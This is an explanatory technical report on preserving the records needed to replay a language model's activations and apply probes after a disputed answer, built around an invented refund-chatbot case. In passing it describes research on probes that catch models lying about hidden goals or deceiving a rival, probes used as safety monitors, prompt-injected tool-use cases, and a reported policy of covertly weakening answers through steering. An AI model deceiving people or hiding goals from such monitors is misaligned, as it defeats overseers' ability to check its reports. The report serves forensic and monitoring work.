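# Preserving and reproducing language model activation evidence after a disputed output

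## What is an activation reading, and why must it usually be reconstructed?

An activation reading is a measurement of a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing or producing text. Researchers usually take readings with a probe, a small classifier used to detect some property of the model's state, such as whether the model represents a statement as true. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes began as a diagnostic for studying models and later became live safety monitors. The activations behind an answer given months ago are usually gone, so an expert has to compute them again to get a reading.

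The running example in this report is an invented case. A travel company runs a customer assistant on a large language model. A customer asks whether she can get her booking fee back, and the assistant replies, "Yes, the booking fee is refundable." This is false, because the terms that the company includes in the model's instructions rule out any refund of the fee. The customer books, cancels, loses the money and complains. Eight months after the conversation, an expert is asked what the model represented about the fee when it wrote "refundable". The company has a log of the chat, but nobody recorded the activations.

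### One token through the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an integer id. The software turns the company's instructions, the customer's question and whatever the model has already written into one list of ids. Suppose the list ends with the ids for "Yes, the booking fee is", and the model has to supply the next token.

The model first looks up a vector, a row of numbers, for each token. That vector starts a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the residual stream: every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can come to carry something about "fee" and about the refund terms far back in the instructions. A small feed-forward network,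 the MLP, then works on each position separately. With the normalisation steps left out, the equations that Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, set down for position p come to this:

after attention = h(p) + Attention(h(1), …, h(p))

next layer's h(p) = after attention + MLP(after attention)

The vectors h are the activations that most probes read. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and each vector has 8,192 numbers, according to *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026). That makes about 655,000 residual-stream numbers per token.

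After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "is" into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose "refundable" gets 0.62 and "not" gets 0.30. A sampling algorithm then picks a token, usually with the help of random numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for checking whether a provider ran the model it advertised, also treats sampling as a separate step from producing the logits. In this case the algorithm picked "refundable", and the software added that token to the list and repeated the computation for the next one. If it had picked "not", the customer would have read a correct answer, but the activations at "is" would have been exactly the same.

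So it matters which position the expert reads. The model chose "refundable" from the vector at "is". The vector at "refundable" comes from the next step, when that word is already part of the input. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) places its probes at the position whose next-token probabilities make up the answer, which it calls the answer-prediction position. A reading is hard to interpret without its layer and position, since another expert could take a different reading from the same sentence.

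### What survives the conversation

A service runs the computation in two phases. Prefill processes all the known tokens in one pass and yields the first new token. Decode then produces the remaining tokens one at a time. For each new token, attention needs two vectors from every earlier token at every layer: a key, which determines how much attention the earlier token gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. The serving engine stores these in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. *PrefillOnly* (2025) estimates that the cache takes about 12 GB for 100,000 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. The inference stack is everything that runs the weights, including the serving engine, its GPU programs (kernels), drivers, number formats, parallelism settings and hardware.

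The residual stream is kept for the shortest time. Once a layer has used a vector, the engine reuses its memory, often before the next word reaches the customer's screen. The KV cache is kept longer because a follow-up message repeats the earlier conversation, so the engine can reuse the cached results. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes serving systems that hold the cache after a request has finished, sometimes move it to the host computer's memory, and evict it when space runs short.

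Commercial services also limit how long they keep cached entries. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation gives entries a minimum life of five minutes or one hour. They are held only in memory and deleted promptly afterwards. OpenAI's guide to the same feature gives a minimum of 30 minutes or 12 hours on newer models and a maximum of 24 hours. The text may last longer, though not necessarily at the provider. Under its *API and data retention* policy, Anthropic does not retain API prompts and outputs by default, except for certain recent models, where it requires 30 days. After eight months, the travel company's own log may be the only copy of the conversation.

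Deleting the cache adds computing time but loses little information. Qasim and colleagues showed that keys and values can be computed from the residual stream by fixed arithmetic, although in layers with a sliding attention window the keys also require the token's position within the window. They then had six models generate 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the most probable token, and the outputs were identical. The models were small, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and agreement between output tokens is a weaker result than agreement between activations. The experiment still supports the basic point that the cache saves computation and holds no independent record of the model's processing.

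### How a probe turns a vector into a verdict

The simplest common probe is linear. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define it as a logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token. Its formula is

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training on labelled examples fixes w and b. The product w · h means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The analyst then compares the score with a threshold. Many researchers, including those behind *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), first pass the score through the logistic function, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.

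This example uses a vector of three numbers instead of 8,192. Let w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, and let a score above zero mean "represented as true". If the vector at the chosen position is h = (0.4, 1.0, −0.6), the product of w and h is 0.8 − 1.0 − 0.3 = −0.5, and adding b gives a score of −1.0. The logistic function converts this to about 0.27. The probe would classify the refund claim as "not represented as true".

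Some readings are less direct. Hollinsworth and colleagues' most complex probe reads six layers and many tokens together. They also often append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" with a ready-made reply, then read the activations over those added tokens. The refund conversation never contained those tokens, so even a complete recording of it would lack the vectors needed by a probe that reads them, and the expert would have to run the model again.

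### Recording, replay and regeneration

A recording is a copy of the activations that the service saved while it was answering the customer. It is the most direct evidence, but its usefulness depends on what was saved. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) applied a probe to activations averaged over each whole response, and acknowledges in its discussion that a decisive version of the test would have required storing the raw activations. Similarly, if a live monitor saved its score for the refund answer but not the activation vector, the expert would have the score but could not try another probe.

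To replay an answer, the expert feeds the recorded prompt and answer back through the model without generating any new text. Researchers do this routinely and call it teacher forcing. In *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), for example, the model first generates an answer of T tokens to a prompt of P tokens, and a second pass over all P + T tokens then extracts the final-layer vectors. The model picked the first answer token from the vector at the last prompt token, one position earlier than a reader might expect.

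Replay does not depend on getting the same random draw again. Write θ for the weights and x(1), …, x(p) for the tokens up to position p. The activation at layer ℓ is then

h(ℓ, p) = F(ℓ; θ, x(1), …, x(p)) + rounding error

and the sampler's random numbers appear nowhere in it. The draw decided which token joined the list, and the log already contains the result. Nor does it matter that the replay includes words the model had yet to write when it reached "is", because attention looks only backwards and later tokens cannot change an earlier vector. Karvonen and colleagues make use of this in their verification method. Prefill and decode perform the same mathematical operations, they point out, so a checker can submit the prompt and answer as one sequence and obtain the activations at every position at once, often at three to five times the throughput of the original generation. They also note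 an exception to the clean formula: in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, the route can depend on other customers' requests in the same batch.

Both inputs to F, the tokens and the weights, must match the original run. The tokens include some that a customer never sees. Before replaying its stored answers, *Confidently Deceptive* had to restore the markers that separate one model's hidden reasoning from its final reply. The weights matter just as much. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models trained so that the same denial of a hidden goal was a lie from one and honest from the other, then removed the written reasoning to leave transcripts of identical structure. Their probe distinguished the two sets of activations with an AUC of 99.5%. (AUC, or AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative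 one; 50% is guessing.) If the expert ran the correct text of the refund conversation through a successor of the original model, the resulting activations would be the successor's.

Regeneration gives the model only the prompt and has it answer again. In the refund case, the new answer might well be "No, the booking fee is not refundable", and from the word "not" onwards the expert would be examining the state behind a different, true statement. The answer can change even if the model always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 such runs of one prompt on Qwen-3-235B gave 80 different outputs. Tiny rounding differences changed which token was chosen when the probabilities were close, and the texts then diverged. Regeneration can still show how often the model makes the false claim when asked again, which is evidence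 about its behaviour but a poor substitute for the state behind this particular answer.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters under different batch sizes and number formats, and compared each probe's verdicts between pairs of runs. Only 0.12–0.15% of verdicts changed where the generated tokens matched, compared with 12.9% where they had diverged. This roughly hundredfold gap is a good reason to hold the text fixed, although the probes classified sentiment and spam rather than truthfulness, and the study compared pairs of decoding runs rather than a decoding run with a later replay in a single pass.

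### How close is close enough

Because of the rounding term in the formula, a replay can match the original bitwise, with every number identical, or only to within rounding. Karvonen and colleagues call bitwise reproduction "rarely achievable in practice", because a different batch, kernel or GPU can change the order of additions and therefore the last digits. For two models in 32-bit arithmetic, Khatri found that prompt activations were almost entirely bitwise identical across batch sizes, but activations at the generated tokens agreed only to within rounding.

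The weaker standard is reproduction within tolerance, which means that the differences are no larger than those between honest runs of the same model. That range has to be measured. Karvonen and colleagues measure it with a calibration set from trusted hardware, which can pool several acceptable configurations, and they flag a result only when it falls outside the pooled spread. In the three-number example, a replay might return (0.41, 0.99, −0.6) instead of (0.4, 1.0, −0.6). The score moves from −1.0 to −0.97, and the verdict does not change. If the original score had been −0.01, the same shift of 0.03 would have reversed the verdict, so an expert should report the score's distance from the threshold along with the verdict.

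A forensic reading of this kind requires faithfully reproduced activations, but they do not make the probe valid. Jayabahu trained a model to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted only on the ally conversations, where the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, scored an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival conversations, almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on bit-for-bit identical activations, so a more accurate replay could not have shown which probe was valid.

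## What has to be on file to replay one answer?

Records of the refund conversation help the expert recompute activations only if they identify the tokens, the weights, or the software and hardware that determine the rounding error. The expert therefore needs the exact token ids, which many customers of commercial services never receive, but not the temperature setting.

### The exact tokens

The travel company logged text, which does not fully determine the tokens. A tokenizer encodes a string in one standard way, but other token sequences can decode to the same string, and a model may generate one of those. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), an account of how the training framework Miles handles token ids, gives the example of a model that writes "Hel" and "lo" as separate tokens. If someone stores the word as text and encodes it again, the tokenizer returns the single token "Hello"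 instead of the original pair.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often this happens by sampling 2,048 answers from each of four models in each of three settings, decoding them to text and encoding the text again. One small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had mismatches in 4.1% or 5.2% of its answers to maths word problems, depending on the prompt format. In every other setting at most 0.39% of answers changed, and the mismatches never covered more than 0.08% of all tokens. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on watermarking generated text, cites a much higher figure for the older Llama 2 7B, with at least one change in 33.6% of 200-token texts, although fewer than 0.3% of tokens change. A low rate per token adds up over a long text. If each token independently has a 0.2% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰,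 or about 33%, for 200 tokens, and under 2% for the refund answer, which has fewer than ten.

The damage also depends on where the mismatch falls. Suppose the model wrote "refundable" as "refund" and "able", and the tokenizer merges them on re-encoding. The vector at "is", which comes before the mismatch, stays the same because all the earlier tokens match, so a probe there would be unaffected. The vectors at "refund" and "able" have no exact counterparts in the replay, and every later token shifts one position earlier, so a probe that averages over the whole answer would use a slightly different set of vectors.

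*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes servers that receive the whole conversation as structured data at every turn, then rebuild and re-encode the prompt instead of reusing the token ids from the previous turn. The same sentence can therefore have different token ids when the model rereads it than when the model wrote it. If the customer had asked "Are you sure?" and the dispute were about the second reply, the expert would need the first reply as the server re-encoded it. The safest record is the full list of prompt and answer ids for the request in dispute.

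A company that runs the model itself can get this list of token ids easily. According to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, the open-source serving engine vLLM has had an option since version 0.10.2 to return the token ids of the fully formatted prompt and the answer. Customers of a closed service may not have this option. According to Microsoft's documentation for the training tool Agent Lightning, OpenAI's public API returns token counts and log probabilities but no token ids. Storage is not an obstacle, since a 3,000-token conversation takes 12 KB at four bytes per id.

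### What the customer never saw

Before the tokenizer runs, a chat template turns the list of messages into one string and marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. According to vLLM, a single Llama model can work with several templates, so the same messages can produce different tokens in different software. Templates can also reformat text. In an example from LMSYS, a model writes a tool call, a structured request to run a program, as compact JSON. The engine parses it, and on the next turn the template prints it with a space after every comma and colon, which changes the token ids but not the meaning. Dong and Qin tested cases they had constructed to probe this problem. Re-applying a chat template left the text unchanged in two of six cases, and reprinting a tool call left it unchanged in none of nine. Because the cases were chosen for this purpose, the counts do not estimate how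 common the problem is.

The expert can recompute the activations from the saved token ids without the template or the tokenizer, and needs the tokenizer only to find which id stands for "refundable". Without the ids, the expert needs the exact versions of the template and the tokenizer.

The system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, contains the refund terms. Without it, the expert would examine a model that had never received those terms. Using a later version with reworded terms would be a harder mistake to notice, because the replay would run normally and return plausible activations. The provider may also have added instructions or other material. Anthropic's support pages list memory, content from connected services, web search results and files among the inputs its models receive besides the user's message. For retrieved documents and tool results, the company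 should save the passages themselves, in the order the model received them. A link to the refund policy is not enough if someone has since edited the page, and the name of a search index does not identify the passages the search returned.

If the model wrote private reasoning before "Yes, the booking fee is refundable", the file must include the exact reasoning tokens, because they came earlier in the sequence and the vector at "is" depends on them. A summary can't replace them because it consists of different tokens, but the travel company may have only a summary. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, directs customers who want to see the reasoning to a summarised version and warns that safety classifiers may decline a request to write the reasoning out in the answer. The model's developer or host would then have to supply the original.

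An accurate replay may need to leave out reasoning from earlier turns. LMSYS describes default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 that remove any reasoning from before the user's latest message. An expert who restored it would give the model context that it did not originally have. The same applies when an application shortens or summarises a long conversation to fit the model's limits. If the software had cut the refund terms before the disputed turn, replaying the complete transcript would restore them, and the probe might then detect knowledge of terms that were not in the model's input when it answered.

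Images need their own record because in many models the token ids only mark where an image goes, and the content enters as vectors computed from the pixels. The uploaded file may differ from what the model processed. Anthropic's API, for example, may resize an image unless the customer explicitly marks it to have the request rejected instead. The expert needs either the processed image, or the original file together with the exact preprocessing code.

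### Weights and changes at run time

A hash of the weight files lets the expert confirm that a surviving copy is the one that served the customer. With the common SHA-256 algorithm, the hash takes 32 bytes, but it cannot restore weights that nobody kept. The record should also identify any adapter, a small set of extra weights that tailors a model to a task or customer. If the travel company had fine-tuned an adapter on its own support chats, replaying the base model alone would compute a different function.

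Some services change the computation without touching the weights. Activation steering adds a chosen vector v to the residual stream with some strength α, so that the vector at the affected layer becomes h + αv. For a linear probe at that layer, the effect on the score is simple:

steered score = unsteered score + α(w · v)

In the three-number example, if v = (0.5, −0.5, 0) and α = 1, then w · v is 1.5. Steering therefore raises the score from −1.0 to 0.5 and changes the verdict from "not represented as true" to "represented as true". If the service had steered the model and nobody recorded it, the expert would report the wrong verdict even with the exact tokens and weights.

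A change to the logits works differently because the service applies it after the last layer, so it cannot alter the activations for tokens already on record. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) writes such a policy as z′ = z + λs, where z holds the model's logits, s scores each token according to the operator's aim, and λ sets the strength. If the model gave "refundable" a probability of 0.30 and a rule meant to increase sales added 1.34 to its logit, the probability would rise to 0.62. The replay would return the right activations, but without a record of the rule, the expert might attribute the answer to the model alone.

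Camargo proves that a customer cannot use outputs alone to distinguish a steered model from a different model that behaves the same way, because a suitable logit policy can produce any probability distribution over the tokens that the base model could already output. Logit changes and activation steering also leave no trace in the prompt. Camargo does not claim that any commercial assistant secretly promotes products in this way, and the examples are hypothetical.

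Undisclosed steering has, however, been a stated policy of at least one major developer. In June 2026, the software developer Simon Willison quoted the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on his blog. For certain requests related to building frontier language models, the card described safeguards that would use "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" to make the model less effective (Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The user would still get an answer, with no sign that the safeguards had weakened it (Fortune, 2026). After criticism, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. A question about a booking fee would probably not have triggered them, but each of the three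 methods changes activations, and under the original policy the customer's log would have shown an ordinary reply from Fable 5.

The record also has to cover number formats, the serving engine, parallelism settings and the type of GPU. Quantization changes the function that the model computes, so the expert must know it as well as the weights. The other settings mostly affect the last digits. An expert can replay the answer without them but will have trouble saying how large a difference to expect. For mixture-of-experts models, the record also needs the routing, since other customers' requests can influence which weights process a token. LMSYS reports that Miles keeps the chosen experts for each token alongside the token's ID, which shows that a service can record the routing.

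### Temperature, top-p and seed

Sampling turns a model's logits into a token. The logits are divided by the temperature T before the softmax, so a low T favours the most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. The seed fixes the random numbers used to pick the token from that set. These steps happen after the model has computed the activations at that position.

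In the refund example, "refundable" had a probability of 0.62 and "not" had 0.30 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, they would be about 0.80 and 0.19. With top-p at 0.6, "refundable" would be the only candidate left. None of these changes would affect the vector at "is".

The expert does need the settings to test whether this model would have produced these tokens, so losing them makes the replay harder to authenticate. For example, the recorded answer might continue with "not" where the replay gives "refundable" a probability of 0.62 and "not" 0.30. That would be unremarkable with top-p at 0.95, but with top-p at 0.6 the model could not have chosen "not", so the record must contain an error, perhaps in the prompt, the model version or the settings themselves. The seed allows a stricter test because it can determine which token is drawn, although a service may not reproduce the draw exactly.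 In its Azure documentation, Microsoft promises only a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed.

### When another model or a filter wrote the answer

A customer may ask for one model and receive an answer from another. Anthropic describes an optional fallback system in which the API sends requests that a safety classifier declines to a second model. The response names the model that produced the returned message. If the classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the second model continues from the partial text, and a marker shows where it took over.

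Suppose one model had written "Yes, the booking fee" and a fallback model had continued "is refundable". To find the vector that led to "refundable", the expert would have to run the whole sentence through the fallback model. The expert would have to leave out the first model's hidden reasoning, because the API passes only the text of the partial answer to the fallback model. To examine the first model's contribution, the expert would replay the opening words through the first model with its reasoning included.

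Identifying the model that produced an answer can require several fields of the API response. When a streamed answer is handed off mid-sentence, the opening message contains the requested model's name, and the fallback model's name comes later. On the next turn, the service may go directly to the fallback model, which Anthropic calls sticky routing, and it keeps that choice for about an hour. A turn routed this way has no handoff marker, but the model field still gives the correct name. Applications also keep their own records. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, explains that the coding tool Claude Code logged model switches in a separate event rather than in the answer. The travel company would have lost this information if it had saved only the words on the customer's screen.

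Safety filters can also make the log differ from the model's own output. If a filter had changed "The fee is usually refundable" to "Yes, the booking fee is refundable", replaying the displayed sentence would yield activations for words that the model never generated. The model would have processed those words only if the conversation continued and the application sent the edited sentence back in the prompt. The record therefore needs the original ids, the edited text and the position where the edit began. Automatic corrections can matter too. According to vLLM, the parser for tool calls sometimes repairs faulty JSON, which hides the model's error.

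Sometimes the original text never reaches the customer. When a classifier interrupts a non-streamed answer, Anthropic's API response omits the first model's partial text and gives only its token count. A customer who saved the complete response would still need the host's records to replay the missing text.

### What customers get back from the API

API responses usually identify the model by name. Some names include a date, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which narrows the answer to one release. The names in Anthropic's examples, such as claude-opus-4-8, have no date. Neither kind of name includes a hash of the weights or specifies the number format, engine or hardware.

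In 2023, OpenAI introduced a more informative field, the system fingerprint, which OpenAI (2023) described as an identifier for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings that produced an answer. The company said the fingerprint would change when it updated the numerical configuration of its servers, perhaps a few times a year. A fingerprint can help match an answer to a configuration, but it does not contain the settings, so the expert would still need OpenAI to look them up.

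The field may also be empty. In the forum thread *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, one customer reports getting no fingerprint, and another says the feature stopped working for nearly every model. Users in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* describe the seed setting as deprecated in one OpenAI interface and missing from a newer one. These are customers' accounts and may not hold for every model. A company that plans to rely on either feature should at least check that its own responses contain the data.

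Log probabilities are a useful addition where a service offers them. OpenAI's API reference lists them as an option for each output token. The expert can compare them with the probabilities from a replay, although log probabilities do not reveal the activations.

### Labels, hashes and manifests

An expert who rebuilds a prompt from a text log should say so, because the result is weaker evidence than a replay of the saved input. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026), a study of probes on tool-using models, labels every activation by its provenance. The label "exact_prefix" means the activation came from the exact input exported at the point under study, while "normalized_replay" means the software reconstructed the prompt from saved fields. Sinha ranks exact-prefix replay as stronger. Another label marks actions that the model under study generated itself, rather than ones the researcher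 inserted.

In the refund case, the host's saved token ids would support the label "exact_prefix". A prompt assembled from the travel company's chat log and a copy of the template would be labeled "normalized_replay", even if the expert believed every token was correct.

Every run in the study also produces a manifest, a file listing the model, layer and sampling settings. Each record adds the prompt's source and hash. This bookkeeping exposed a serious mistake early in the project. The prompts included proposed tool calls and information about the attack, which leaked what the probes were supposed to predict and inflated the results. Sinha removed this material. An expert could make the same mistake by pasting in a case file that began "Customer wrongly told that the fee was refundable", because the probe might react to that heading.

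Sinha found that probes separated attacked from clean cases about equally well with exact prefixes (AUROC 1.000) and normalized replays (AUROC 0.999). However, the two sets of prompts came from different points in each case, so the comparison does not test whether a rebuilt prompt reproduces the original activations.

For replay, the hash should cover the token ids as well as the text. The two tokens "Hel" and "lo" produce the same text as the single token "Hello", and therefore the same text hash, but the model processes them differently.

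### How much detail should an audit trail keep?

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a chronological, tamper-evident record of how an organisation builds, approves and runs a language model. For a deployed system, the record would include the model version, the time and place of deployment, the application that called it, prompt policies, sampling settings, retrieval and tool configurations, and safety layers, as well as who approved the system and who could change it. One example in the paper resembles the refund case. A bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage, the customer later learns that it was unsuitable, and investigators have to establish which version and settings were live.

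They write that the aim is "not to preserve every low-level knob" but to keep enough to understand the system's behaviour. That is reasonable for their purpose, since an investigator can learn who approved a faulty prompt without knowing which GPU program multiplied the matrices. Replay requires a different set of records. Their list includes sampling settings, which the activations do not depend on, while a low-level choice such as 4-bit weights can change every activation. A service deciding what to drop should ask whether a setting affects the tokens, the weights or the computation, however technical it seems.

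Ojewale and colleagues' approach to privacy creates a bigger problem. To limit the sensitive data in the trail, they allow it to store hashes and redacted summaries of requests, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access controls. If those logs disappear, the hash can confirm that a surviving transcript is genuine but cannot recover a missing one. They also suggest that organisations unwilling to share raw data exchange signed pointers and hashes. This would suit the refund case, where the host could vouch for the travel company's transcript without giving the company access to internal systems.

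The host can save the engine version, number formats, parallelism settings and hardware once for each deployment, instead of copying them for every customer, and add a deployment identifier to each request. The trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose already has such identifiers. Each request's record then has to hold only the tokens, attachments, model routing and any request-specific changes.

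The table applies this to the refund case, assuming the travel company reaches the developer's model through a cloud host. The sizes are estimates for a 3,000-token conversation and a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each.

| Item | Likely holder | Rough size | Consequence of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer token ids | Host; travel company if the API returns them | 12 KB | The expert must re-encode the text and may get different tokens |
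| Tokenizer and chat template | Developer and host | About 10 MB | None for the activations if the ids survive; otherwise the rebuilt prompt may be wrong |
| System prompt with refund terms | Travel company; host or developer for their own additions | A few KB | The replayed model has not seen the terms |
| Retrieved passages, tool results and processed images | Travel company; host for processed images | KB to several MB | The model's context is incomplete or altered |
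| Hidden reasoning | Developer or host | A few KB | The activations in the answer follow from a different context |
| Weights | Developer; possibly host | 140 GB | The expert cannot replay this model |
| Adapter, if any | Developer, host or travel company | Tens to hundreds of MB | The replay uses a different function |
| Hash of weights and adapter | Developer and host | 32 bytes per file | The expert cannot confirm that surviving files are the right ones |
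| Steering vector and strength | Developer or host | 16 KB per layer | The probe's verdict may be wrong |
| Logit rules, filter edits and original output | Host; travel company for its own filters | A few KB | The expert may attribute the wrong words or preferences to the model |
| Model routing and fallback record | Host; travel company if it saved the full response | Under 1 KB | The expert may replay the wrong model |
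| Number format, engine, parallelism and GPU type | Host | A few KB per deployment | The replay differs from the original by an unknown amount |
| Temperature, top-p and seed | Travel company and host | Under 100 bytes | The activations are unaffected, but the expert cannot fully test whether the model would have produced the answer |

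## Does the model that gave the answer still exist?

The travel company's log contains the name of the model that answered the customer. Eight months later, a request using that name may run different weights, run the same weights in different software, or return an error message. Before replaying the refund answer, the expert has to find out which version produced it and whether anyone still has a copy.

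### What can change behind a model name

Some model names are aliases, which a provider can redirect from one fixed release, or snapshot, to another. Google says in its cloud documentation that its auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. For example, gemini-2.0-flash points to the snapshot gemini-2.0-flash-001. If the log contains only an alias, the expert needs the provider's release dates to work out which snapshot was used. However, an undated name is not always an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, claude-opus-4-5 and claude-opus-4-5-20251101 are two names for the same model, and the company will retire both together.

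Release dates may not show which version gave the disputed answer, because a provider can introduce a new version gradually. In a staged rollout, the provider sends a small share of requests to the new version first and increases the share if nothing breaks. In an A/B test, the service splits its customers between two versions to compare them. In either case, two people who request the same model in the same minute can get answers from different versions, and only the host's routing records would show which version generated the statement that the customer's fee was refundable.

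The travel company can also change the assistant by replacing its adapter or rewording its instructions, while the base model's name stays the same. A company that keeps its instructions on a provider's servers can lose old versions if the provider ends the service. OpenAI plans to shut down its reusable prompt objects on November 30, 2026, and tells customers to move the prompts into their own code. If the travel company copied only its current prompt, it could lose the wording that was live eight months earlier.

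The serving engine changes fastest. Luu counted 1,918 changes merged into vLLM in June 2026, an average of 64 a day, in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*. The project has aimed for a new release every two weeks since November 2025, or about 17 releases in eight months. Most changes don't affect a given model, but Luu warns that one can "nudge a model's outputs just enough on one backend to matter".

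A version number does not fully identify the software either. Each vLLM release comes as 11 container images, which package the engine with the libraries it needs, and 7 Python packages for different hardware. The libraries can also change separately. Luu describes tests that passed on Monday and crashed on Wednesday because the build had picked up a new version of FlashInfer, a library vLLM depends on. The project's test system now uses a fixed version of every library. A host can preserve its own library versions by archiving the exact container image it runs. Luu's team runs the same image, byte for byte, on several types of GPU, so the host would also need to record its hardware.

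### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how overlapping faults in the company's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Each fault affected a different set of models and servers.

The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in load balancing on August 29 increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had much worse service than others. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, but it did not reach all of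 Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, until September 18.

The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

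The third fault was in the code that selects tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, because operations running at different numerical precision could differ on which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in the operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. That operation returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the problem on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4, then reversed it for Opus 3 on September 12 after user complaints consistent with the bug.

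A fault of this kind could badly mislead an expert in the refund case. Suppose the model had given "not" a probability of 0.62 and "refundable" 0.30, but the bug had made the software drop "not", so the customer read the same false sentence. A replay would return the correct activations, and a sound probe might well indicate that the model represented the fee as non-refundable. An expert who did not know about the bug could take this as a sign that the model had lied, when a sampling failure had produced the false word. The replay would also show that "not" was more probable, but that alone would prove little.

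It is harder to tell whether the other two faults changed the activations. Anthropic did not publish how the long-context servers' configuration differed from the normal one. If it encoded token positions differently, for instance, the activations would have differed too, and a replay on a normal server would not reproduce them.

Users began complaining about the problems in early August, but the complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The token-selection bug appeared only intermittently, depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never managed to reproduce it on Sonnet 4, even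 though its engineers had the weights, the servers and recent deployment records. An outside expert would therefore have little hope of recreating such a fault eight months later. A dated list of known incidents and a record of which server handled the request would be more useful than trying to recreate it.

### The same model on different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can host the model, each with its own software. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became a well-known example of how much that software can matter. Karvonen and colleagues, summarizing Moonshot's comparison of vendors, report that some hosts reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference implementation on rough measures of how the model called tools.

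vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such gap to its causes. An engineer sent the benchmark's 4,000 requests to Kimi K2 on vLLM 0.11.0. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 valid tool calls on the same benchmark, and the vLLM setup made 218. The largest problem was in the chat template. vLLM did not pass on a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the prompt ended right after the user's message and the model often continued the text instead of answering. In other prompts, an empty message from earlier in the conversation turned into a piece of programming notation in the model's input. A third problem arose after generation, when vLLM's parser rejected tool calls whose identifiers were in a slightly different format from the official one.

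The model's developers then corrected the template, and the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the results table, or 971 according to the text below it. Part of the remaining gap came from calls to tools the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents such calls by restricting which tokens the model can choose, which vLLM did not do at the time.

The template errors matter most for a replay because they changed the tokens and therefore the activations. An expert who used the corrected template would replay a different prompt from the one the faulty host used. The correction also went into the model's public repository under the same model name, with no new weights, so the expert would need the repository's commit (the identifier of one saved state of its files) as well as the name. The parser error happened after the model had finished generating its output, so it would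 have changed what the application received but not the activations.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the company's own service and those of third parties, and traces many of the unusual benchmark scores to incorrect sampling settings. Moonshot has since published a broader set of checks, which take about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. They include long mathematical answers, which can expose KV cache errors and quantization damage that short tests miss. A host that passes them behaves much like Moonshot's service on those tasks, but may still compute slightly different activations.

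### Retired, archived or deleted

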